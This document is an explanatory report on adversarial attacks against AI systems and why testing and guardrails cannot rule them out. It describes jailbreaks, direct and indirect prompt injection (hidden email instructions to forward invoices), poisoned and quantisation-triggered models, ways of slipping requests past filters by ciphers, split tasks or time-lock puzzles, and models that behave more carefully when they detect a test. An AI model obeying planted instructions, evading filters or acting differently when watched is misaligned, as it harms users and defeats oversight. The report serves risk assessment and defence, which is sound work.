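# Managing the risk of adversarial attacks on AI systems: what organisations need besides testing

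## Adversarial attacks, adversarial testing and risk management

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave, leak information or stop working. For example, someone attacks a translation program by wording a sentence so that the program will garble it. If the program garbles a sentence that nobody designed to confuse it, that is an ordinary fault. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. It exists alongside ordinary software security because machine-learning systems get their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and an attacker can manipulate that data.

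The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of adversarial attacks and defences against them. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, reports effective attacks at every phase of a system's life, from design and training to daily use. Many organisations respond with adversarial testing, in which they attack their own systems before anyone else does, to find weaknesses they can repair. It is harder to determine how much risk remains after the repairs, and more testing does not settle that question.

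### The main kinds of attack

The best-known attack is evasion, in which someone alters an input so that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) miscategorises it. An image classifier uses a picture's pixels to calculate a score for each category, then outputs the category with the highest score. The attacker looks for a change that shifts the scores a great deal but that a person would hardly notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which pixels to change. Other attackers can send the model many slightly different pictures and compare its answers, or develop the attack on a similar model, since such attacks often work on the target model too. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images led a vision system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and others in which they made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane.

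Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every week on the messages that users mark as "not spam". An advertiser opens some accounts, sends them messages containing the same odd phrase, and marks them all as legitimate. After the next retraining, the filter lets messages with that phrase through. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote NIST's catalogue, says in GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* that controlling a few dozen training samples, a tiny share of the whole set, can be enough.

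An attacker can also poison a finished model and offer it for download. One variant exploits quantisation, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware by storing its numbers at lower precision. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model looked benign at full precision and became harmful once quantised. If a company tests only the full-precision version and then runs the quantised one, its tests can miss the harmful behaviour.

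Other attackers try to extract information about a model's training data. Models can retain pieces of this data, so someone who asks the right questions of a language model trained on company emails may get a real employee's phone number. A subtler attack only reveals whether a given record was in the training data. This can still cause harm. If the model was trained on patient records from an HIV clinic, for example, the attack can reveal that someone was a patient there.

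The remaining attacks target language models, the systems behind chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model may refuse to write a convincing phishing email, but write one when the user asks for a scene in a play in which a fraudster reads such an email aloud.

In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model processes, so that the model follows them. In the direct form, the attacker types them in. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and offer a 90% discount. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap a good deal, since the first term describes a method and the second a result, and people in the field often use both terms loosely.

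In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system will process, and so needs no direct access to the system. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. For example, suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read and send email. A stranger sends the worker a message containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the three latest invoices to a given address. When the worker asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant processes the hidden instruction along with everything else and sends the invoices, without the worker noticing anything unusual.

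Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. The application combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the content of the emails into one long text, and the model computes its output from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the contents of an email. But the model learns this tendency from examples, and a cleverly worded email can override it.

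Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and user data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally clean way to separate commands from data in language models, whose usefulness depends on responding to whatever the text contains.

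NIST's catalogue groups attacks by what the attacker achieves. Evasion appears only under loss of integrity, which covers wrong or manipulated outputs. Prompt injection appears there and under three other headings: making a system unavailable, breaching privacy, and misusing the model for purposes its developer ruled out.

### What adversarial testing consists of

The cheapest form of testing is a benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks. For example, a tester runs a thousand known jailbreak prompts against a model and counts how many work. The share that works is the attack success rate, which means little unless the tester also states who attacked, what they were trying to achieve and how many tries they had. Benchmarks are good for comparing successive versions of a model, but they go out of date quickly because developers train their models against published prompts while attackers move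 on to new ones.

Automated attacks generate new attempts rather than relying on a fixed list. A program, often a second language model, writes an attempt, scores the target's response, revises the attempt and tries again, for thousands of rounds if the budget allows. If the tester has access to the target's internal numbers, the program can use them to calculate promising changes directly, much as in evasion.

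In red teaming, people explore a system by hand and follow up whatever looks odd. The team may include security specialists and people who know the field where the system is used, such as a fraud investigator for a banking assistant. Red teaming is slow, and the results depend heavily on who is on the team, but it is probably the best way to find kinds of attack that nobody had thought to list.

Finally, some organisations run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report. Vassilev and colleagues cite a programme that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expanded in 2024. A bounty draws in more people, with more varied ways of working, than an in-house team, but it attracts only those who would rather have the reward than exploit the weakness.

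Much of this work takes place before release. Vassilev and colleagues note that some developers of generative models, and some companies that build applications on them, include adversarial testing in their evaluation before deployment. Testing can continue after release, and it is worth repeating whenever the model, its instructions or its connections to other software change.

It also matters who does the testing. The developer that builds a model can test it in general, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product or process, has to test what it has added. For example, a bank that connects a model to its customers' accounts creates opportunities for attack that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Outside firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models.

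### Risk and residual risk

Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be, so a weakness alone is not a risk. Vassilev and colleagues define risk similarly, as the extent to which a potential event, such as an attack, threatens a system, together with the severity of the outcome. The simplest way to calculate risk is to multiply likelihood by severity.

In an invented example, a company uses an AI assistant to pay incoming invoices and expects 1,000 attempts at prompt injection a year. If 2% of them succeed and each success costs €5,000, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × €5,000, or €100,000 a year. A filter that cuts the success rate to 0.2% reduces the expected loss to €10,000. If the company also caps the payments the assistant can make without a human signature, so that a successful attack costs at most €1,000, the expected loss falls to at most €2,000.

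That last figure is the residual risk, which remains after all measures are in place and is almost never zero. Somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable by comparing it with the organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk the organisation is ready to bear for that system.

The calculation is crude because an average does not distinguish many small losses, which a company may survive, from a single loss that ruins it. The company also cannot get all the inputs from adversarial testing, which can provide an estimate of the success rate but not of the number of attempts. That number depends on how attractive the target is. Testing also provides little information about the loss from a successful attack, which depends on what the assistant has permission to do. In the example, the payment cap reduced the risk by four fifths even though the model remained just as easy to fool.

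Unlike the fires that home insurers cover, attackers study the defences and repeat whatever works. An attack success rate that the company measured in spring may therefore no longer hold by autumn.

### The question NIST left open

Near the end of their March 2025 catalogue for NIST (NIST AI 100-2e2025), Vassilev and colleagues write that they deliberately left aside one key question: how organisations can make decisions about developing and using AI systems, given the growing variety of attacks and the limits of the available defences.

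Vassilev and colleagues are concerned that many defences are empirical, meaning they have been shown to work only against the attacks used to test them and may fail against others. In cryptography, a designer can often prove that breaking a scheme would be at least as hard as solving some well-studied mathematical problem. Most defences for AI systems have no comparable proof, and several theoretical results, which Vassilev and colleagues mention only briefly, point to limits on what filters and training can achieve. Apostol Vassilev, who supervises a research team at NIST, said in an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that, with existing technology, attacks exceed the available mitigations in both number and power.

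Testing is still useful, and Vassilev and colleagues defend it on practical grounds. Each time a developer finds and fixes a weakness, attackers lose one route, and the next takes more time or skill. Eventually an attack takes more than many would-be attackers can or will put in. An attack may be possible in principle but still demand too much time or skill for anyone who would want to use it.

This defence is partly sound, but it depends on who the attackers are. Making attacks harder stops a bored teenager and probably most casual fraudsters, but it does much less against a patient, well-funded group. The difficulty can also drop overnight, because once somebody posts a working jailbreak, everyone else can copy it.

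Vassilev and colleagues conclude that organisations may need to consider "practices and measures beyond adversarial testing" if they develop models with potentially harmful capabilities or trust models where the stakes are high. They refer readers to existing risk profiles for generative AI, from NIST and from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, rather than listing those practices themselves. They add that securing AI systems will require combining defences specific to machine learning with established methods for building secure software.

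NIST also declines to recommend any level of risk tolerance, because it depends too much on the application. This is reasonable, since a standards institute cannot know how much harm a manipulated answer would do to a particular hospital or games company. But it leaves the hospital with a thorough account of what can go wrong and no procedure for deciding whether to use an AI system. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a firmer recommendation would not have been binding either.

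NIST has since published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (December 2025), the start of a set of guidelines for managing the cybersecurity risk of AI systems. The guidelines are organised around the outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework. In June 2026, NIST presented a mathematical proof to support a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

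The catalogue's successor appeared as a public draft, NIST SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026. Its title and abstract describe the same subject in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". Only the vocabulary has changed, because a September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The purpose is still to give future standards and practice guides a common language, according to the abstract of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which four other authors of the 2025 edition co-wrote.

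The main change in the draft is its attention to AI agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, browsers or databases. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks against these systems and the corresponding defences, and points to a new index of the attacks. NIST does not mention risk tolerance or the decision to deploy in the announcement. Comments on the draft are due by 18 December 2026. The focus on agents makes the question from 2025 more pressing, because a successful prompt injection makes a chatbot give a bad answer, which a person may still catch, but may make an agent send money before anyone can intervene.

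## What a test result says about the risk of attack

Suppose an insurer plans to release an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. An attacker might try to make it reveal another customer's medical file. Before release, the insurer's staff try 3,000 such attacks, and a second language model reads the replies and marks each attack as a success or a failure. None succeeds, so the staff report an attack success rate of 0%, and a manager concludes that the risk is negligible.

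The manager has assumed that the 3,000 attacks were serious attempts, that the second model marked them correctly, that the next attacks will fail too, and that a low success rate means a low risk. Any of these could be wrong.

### What the test counts

Some test sets contain attacks that would do no harm if they worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found some, such as requests for tips on using adult dating apps, that almost any reading of the providers' rules would allow. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such prompts gets a high attack success rate even though its answers are harmless. The insurer should worry more about the opposite problem, a test set of old attacks that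 the developer has already trained the model to refuse.

The judge, meaning the person or program that marks the replies, also makes mistakes. On average, the measured success rate is the share of attacks that succeed and are recognised, plus the share that fail but are wrongly flagged as successes. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 1% of the failures, the measured rate is 0.09% + 1.00%, or 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. The judge's mistakes can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because most of the judge's mistakes are missed successes on one system and false alarms on the other.

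An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, against the same model. The new method had 392 replies per prompt to choose from, and the older one had a single reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful prompts with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one of the 50 replies was harmful.

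### What a clean test rules out

If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n tries is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is implausible if its chance is below 5%, so the largest plausible p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the insurer, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the clean test is compatible with one attack in a thousand succeeding.

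An attacker can try more than once. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 tries, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The table shows the same calculation for other test sizes.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds at that rate |
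|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is at most 1%, the tester needs about 300 times as many failed attacks, with no successes, as the number of attempts the attacker will make. If the tester and the attacker make the same number of attempts, the attacker's chance of success could be as high as 95%, even if all the tester's attempts failed.

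The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that it can make such an effect look more common than it is. A tester who reports "up to 0.1%" means that the test excluded only rates above 0.1%, not that one in a thousand attacks will succeed.

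*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all of them, the upper limit on its true failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to make a clean result less than 5% likely. Kaur concludes, rightly it seems, that such benchmarks are adequate for harms that occur about once in a hundred tries but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

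All these figures depend on the tries being independent, which they rarely are in real test sets. Testers often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the insurer's 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper limit then rises to roughly 0.34%, or to nearly 0.6% if the judge also misses 40% of successful attacks. These corrections are approximate, but both raise the limit.

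The problem is worse for skilled red teamers, who adjust each message based on the last reply. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of a hundred messages as one trial, and would count a second only if someone started again from scratch. Twenty expert campaigns without a successful attack may be far more informative than 2,000 canned prompts, but the 3/n rule doesn't reflect this, because with only twenty trials it gives an upper limit of about 15% on the success rate per campaign.

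When an attack has several stages, the risk that remains after a clean test record also depends on whether a failed attempt loses the progress already made. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests that start an AI agent at each stage of a dangerous task and check whether it gets through. They asked how many attempts an agent that had failed every test could be allowed if its chance of completing the whole task must stay below 1%. With ten failures at each of four stages, the answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

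The same mathematics applies to an attacker who must get a hidden instruction past a filter, make the model follow it and then extract the data. If each of k steps succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × p^k if each failure sends the attacker back to the start, and about (B × p)^k / k! if the attacker keeps the progress already made. With four steps, a probability of 0.1% and 100 attempts, keeping progress makes success tens of thousands of times more likely. A tester therefore needs to know whether an attacker can continue from where the last attempt ended, for example because the assistant stores planted text in its memory.

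### Attackers choose what the test missed

The 3/n limit applies to attacks drawn at random from the same source as the test set, and attackers have no reason to draw from that source. Suppose the insurer's assistant refuses every typed request for another customer's file but complies when the request appears in a photographed form. If the test contained only typed requests, the upper limit applies only to typed requests, and three million clean results would provide no more information about photographed forms than 3,000 did. As Kaur points out, a weakness can lie in a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of what attackers send. Without a further assumption connecting the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate in use.

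Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within a benchmark resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the queries came from ordinary users, and a good set of attacks should differ from ordinary use. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

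Testers can respond by searching for weaknesses the way an attacker would, and a later section describes how defences fared when researchers did this. But a failed search is informative only if it would have succeeded against a weak system and not against a sound one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the same campaign breaks 85% of safe models, a failure lowers the odds by only a third. Testers could estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running their attacks on a model they know to be weak. According to Kaur, laboratories often have such models but almost never report the result.

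Attackers can also choose when to attack. Someone who controls a website that an AI agent consults can keep the site harmless while the developer is testing, then plant instructions in it after the release. The test results are then exactly what they would have been without an attacker, so no analysis of them can reveal the danger. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves this for any finite test, including tests that adapt as they go or use secret random choices.

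The proof also shows that the attacker can cause H × (v − p) × c extra failures on average, where H is the number of uses that nobody inspects after approval, v is the attacker's success rate when active, p is the failure rate without an attacker, and c is the probability that the test approves a system nobody is attacking. With 1,000 uninspected uses, a 50% success rate, no failures without an attacker and a 95% chance of approval, that comes to 475 extra failures. The length of the test is not in the formula, so a longer or stricter test helps only if it also approves fewer systems that nobody is attacking.

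Singh tested this on simulated banking agents. An attacker who waited for approval caused 1.98 extra security violations in every four tasks that followed (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). The attacker does not need to know exactly when the test ends. In another experiment, a language model playing the attacker received only unreliable hints about whether testing was still under way. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that approval had already happened during the test, and a 74% chance afterwards.

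The theorem applies only if approval is permanent, the attacker can notice it and keep access afterwards, and nobody acts on what happens next. These conditions are realistic for a company that tests once and then stops monitoring the system, but the company can change them by continuing to monitor it or by cutting off the attacker's access.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that is more careful when it detects a test will have a lower attack success rate in the test than in service, even against the same attacks.

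### Anderson's million bugs

Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that a defender who keeps looking for new weaknesses, with far more resources than any attacker, should still not expect to win. In his example, which comes from ordinary software, a large product has a million bugs, and each surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of ten million hours of testing a year.

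If there are a million bugs and each surfaces once in a billion hours, one surfaces about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, which is 1% of the total. Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed, and because all the bugs are equally hard to find, there is about a 99% chance that Brian has missed the one Paddy found.

The paper's printed figures of 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance don't follow from its own inputs. They would require 100 million hours of testing a year. The error makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. According to the paper, Brian will have found Paddy's first bug after ten years, but with the stated inputs his chance by then is only about 10%. He would need almost 70 years to have an even chance.

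The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every bug is equally rare. Anderson notes in a later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that testers find the easiest bugs first. Suppose Paddy's bug surfaces once in 100,000 hours rather than once in a billion. Brian's team would expect to run into it 100 times in a year, and has almost certainly fixed it. An attacker with little time is also more likely to find an easy bug than a rare one. So if a system still has easy bugs, a large testing effort protects it well against small attackers.

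Further protection takes more testing as the easy bugs disappear. In the models Anderson uses, the failure rate after t hours of testing and repair is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Halving the failure rate therefore takes as much testing again as has already been done. The bound given by the 3/n rule is also inversely proportional to the amount of testing, for the similar reason that a tester learns about rare events only by waiting for them.

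Testers also don't search at random. Anderson mentions software that seemed very reliable after long testing by one person, but in which a second person quickly found several bugs. With AI systems, this could help or hurt the defender. Many attackers and defenders start from the same published jailbreaks, so a defender has probably seen far more than 1% of what a casual attacker will try. But an attacker with an unusual language or skill may find weaknesses that a team of testers who are similar to one another would miss.

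The 2001 paper discusses some possible ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, but that is still a tiny effort compared with Brian's. A single repair might remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler could for one common type of memory error. Designers could also make the security-critical part so small that testers can find every bug in it.

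Training a language model against one jailbreak may also block similar ones, which resembles the compiler fix. But nobody can list all of a model's weaknesses, so it's hard to know how much of a class of weaknesses the training has removed. Shrinking the critical part looks more promising. The insurer can use ordinary software to limit the assistant to one customer's file at a time, even though it can't make the model small enough to check exhaustively.

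### Forecasting from small tests

When attackers do little more than retry, researchers can forecast their success at a scale they haven't tested. The simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the average success rate per try and N is the number of tries, is unreliable here because it assumes every request has the same chance of success. Suppose a test that tries each harmful request once finds a 1% success rate. If every request has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will succeed on about 63% of them. But the test could give the same result if one request in a hundred always worked and the rest never did, in which case the attacker would still succeed on only 1%.

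Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated how the chance of a successful attack varies between requests. They sent 159 harmful requests to a model 100 times each, counted the successes for each request, and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this distribution, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where α comes from the fitted curve. The forecast share that succeeds within N tries is 1 − (1 − A) × (100/N)^α, where A is the share that succeeded within 100 tries. If A is 60% and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

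The new method's forecasts for 1,000 tries differed from the real results by an average of 1.66 percentage points across three attack methods, two models and two judges. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated tries, was off by 12.04 points. It fails because it estimates a zero chance of success for any request that never worked in 100 tries, and so forecasts that the request will never work. The new method's largest error was about 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

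Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with repeated tries. Random changes to letters and capitals did worse than a trained attack program on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, but overtook it by the fifteenth. An organisation that ranks threats by their success on one try may therefore prepare for the wrong threat.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, in which no attack has succeeded in the test and each attack is worded differently. The method relies on a failed attack still having some probability of success, which may be one in a thousand or one in a billion. For many of their measurements, the researchers could calculate this probability from those the model assigns to each next word, without waiting for a harmful reply.

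The researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a small test and transformed each one to −ln(−ln p). On that scale, the value for the most dangerous query in a set should rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted that line and extended it to larger numbers of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

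Jones and colleagues tested how likely queries were to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method based on a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a system look safer than it is.

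A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of 50 can still be useful, depending on the decision. A developer can tolerate an error of that size if the forecast is one in a billion, but with a forecast of one in a thousand, the true figure could be as high as one in 20, which could turn a minor problem into a serious one.

Both methods assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Feng and colleagues warn that a different set of requests may change their fitted values and every forecast based on them. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and did not test what happens when queries in deployment differ from those in the test. Their largest simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while real services may handle billions of queries. The forecasts are probably best suited to crude automated attacks, where someone runs the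 same program thousands of times. They give at best a lower bound on the danger from an attacker who thinks of something new.

### From a success rate to a risk

A test measures only the success rate of attacks. In the earlier example of the invoice assistant, the insurer also needs the number of attacks and the cost of each success to calculate the risk. The number of attacks depends partly on the success rate, since attackers tend to return to a target where they have succeeded and abandon one where they never do. Multiplying the rate by last year's number of attempts can therefore greatly underestimate the number of successful attacks once somebody has found one that works.

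How much testing is enough also depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Kaur considers someone who starts out undecided whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, and who regards releasing a model with the higher rate as 100 times as bad as delaying one with the lower rate. That person needs 915 clean tests before releasing the model. If the two possible rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the number rises to about 92,000.

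Finally, a result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that success rates can differ from one test session to the next. Changes to the system add to the uncertainty. If the insurer tests the assistant in March and lets it pay small claims from May, the March result doesn't cover the attacks that the payment function makes possible or the money they could cost.

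## What has been proved about the limits of guardrails

Even a test that finds no failures cannot show that an AI system resists every attack, so a proof would be better. But most of the mathematical results on guardrails for language models (the rules, filters and classifiers that block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions) show their limits. Researchers have proved that several kinds of guardrail must fail somewhere. Each proof rests on assumptions, which determine which failures an organisation has to accept and which it can prevent by design.

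### Training a model to refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful replies rarer but not impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring out the harmful behaviour, however rare training has made it.

One proof treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. If an attacker writes a prompt in the style of the bad source, the text that follows is more likely to come from that source. On average, each sentence in that style multiplies the odds of the bad source by at least e^β, where β measures how much the two sources differ. If β is 5, the factor is about 150, so five sentences can overcome odds of a billion to one against the bad source.

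The exact bound on the prompt's length, in sentences, is (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β, where α is the bad source's initial share and ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to 1. If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.1 and β is 5, the bound is 4.9 sentences. The bound depends on the logarithm of α, so training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and picking the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

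The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that has some chance of occurring, but the proof also requires that the bad source stay bad whatever the prompt and stay distinguishable from the good one. A model that gives a dangerous answer at random once in a million replies has no such source for an attacker to bring out. Nobody has separated a real model into two sources, so the researchers used a stand-in, a copy of Llama 2 (released in 2023) that they fine-tuned to be disagreeable. When they put its output into prompts for the ordinary chat version, that version became disagreeable after about three sentences, which shows that the mechanism works on at least one model.

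If the assumptions hold, refusal training protects much better against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Limiting prompt length would help in theory, but a four-sentence limit would make most assistants useless.

### Filters that judge meaning

An organisation that cannot rely on the model to refuse can put a separate filter on the model's replies. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a filter that judges what a reply means cannot be complete.

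The first result concerns replies that contain programs. Henry Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, but makers of antivirus software struggle with the same problem on real ones.

Their second argument also covers replies of limited length. A user can ask the model to shift every letter of its answer three places along the alphabet, so that "the answer" becomes "wkh dqvzhu". A more complex code could turn a forbidden text into a recipe for soup, and for any reply the filter permits, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that reply. If the user might know any code, the filter has to either block every reply or allow every reply.

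This assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes and that the filter examines only the reply. A filter that also examines the request can look for the coding instructions, although Rice's theorem may also apply to judging them. In practice, an attacker who doesn't know the reply in advance has to use a general-purpose cipher, and its output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can block.

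The third argument is probably the most useful to attackers. Someone who wants a program that steals passwords can ask for its parts in separate conversations: an email that invites the recipient to open an attachment, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each part has legitimate uses, and the filter never receives the whole program. The attacker needs to know how to divide the task and combine the parts, so this method helps a competent programmer more than a novice.

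Glukhov and colleagues also describe a way around this limit, in which the system can choose only from pre-approved texts with blanks to fill in. An insurer, for example, could have staff check 200 such replies one by one. But if customers can still type whatever they like, a worst-case attacker could in theory spell out a forbidden text through the system's choice of replies. With two permitted replies, each answer can carry one bit, so a text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 questions. Restricting the questions to approved forms as well would prevent this, but it would leave the insurer with little more than a lookup table.

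### Filters weaker than the model

A filter that runs on every message usually has to use less compute than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it so that no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the harmless ones.

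The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set and slow to solve. The setter multiplies two large primes to get a number n, then asks for the result of squaring some number a billion times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The setter can use the primes to get the answer in a few thousand multiplications.

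The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits, so the attacker uses them in place of the random numbers fed to a program that writes harmless prompts. The prompt it produces looks like any other. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter with time for only a million squarings cannot detect that the prompt contains a hidden request.

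Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, since it is built to find and solve such puzzles. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The warning is fair, but the theorem shows only that some models defeat every filter that needs little computation, and the model an insurer has bought may not be one of them. The paper's broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, goes further than the proof.

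A second theorem covers output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. It applies where harm is hard to recognise. The paper's example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs.

The practical lesson is to check whether the filter can process everything the model can. If the insurer's assistant accepts photographs and forty languages but its filter handles only English text, an attacker can get past the filter without cryptography, by sending a photograph or writing in another language.

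Some filters rewrite suspicious prompts before the model processes them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Defense Trilemma* that such a filter cannot leave all safe prompts unchanged, make every prompt safe, and give similar prompts similar rewrites at the same time. If a series of safe prompts comes ever closer to the line between safe and unsafe, the filter leaves each of them unchanged. It must then also leave the prompt on the line unchanged, because otherwise similar prompts would get dissimilar rewrites. The researchers verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematics.

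The theorem does not cover filters that block prompts outright, because blocking is the kind of jump it excludes. A prompt exactly on the line between safe and unsafe may also do little harm if the organisation has drawn that line cautiously. Clearly unsafe prompts are certain to get through only if danger also rises more steeply beyond the line than the rewriting can reduce it.

### Vassilev's extension of Gödel's theorem

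Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends this result to all AI guardrails, from cleaning training data to monitoring a system in use. The paper represents them all as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof is valid.

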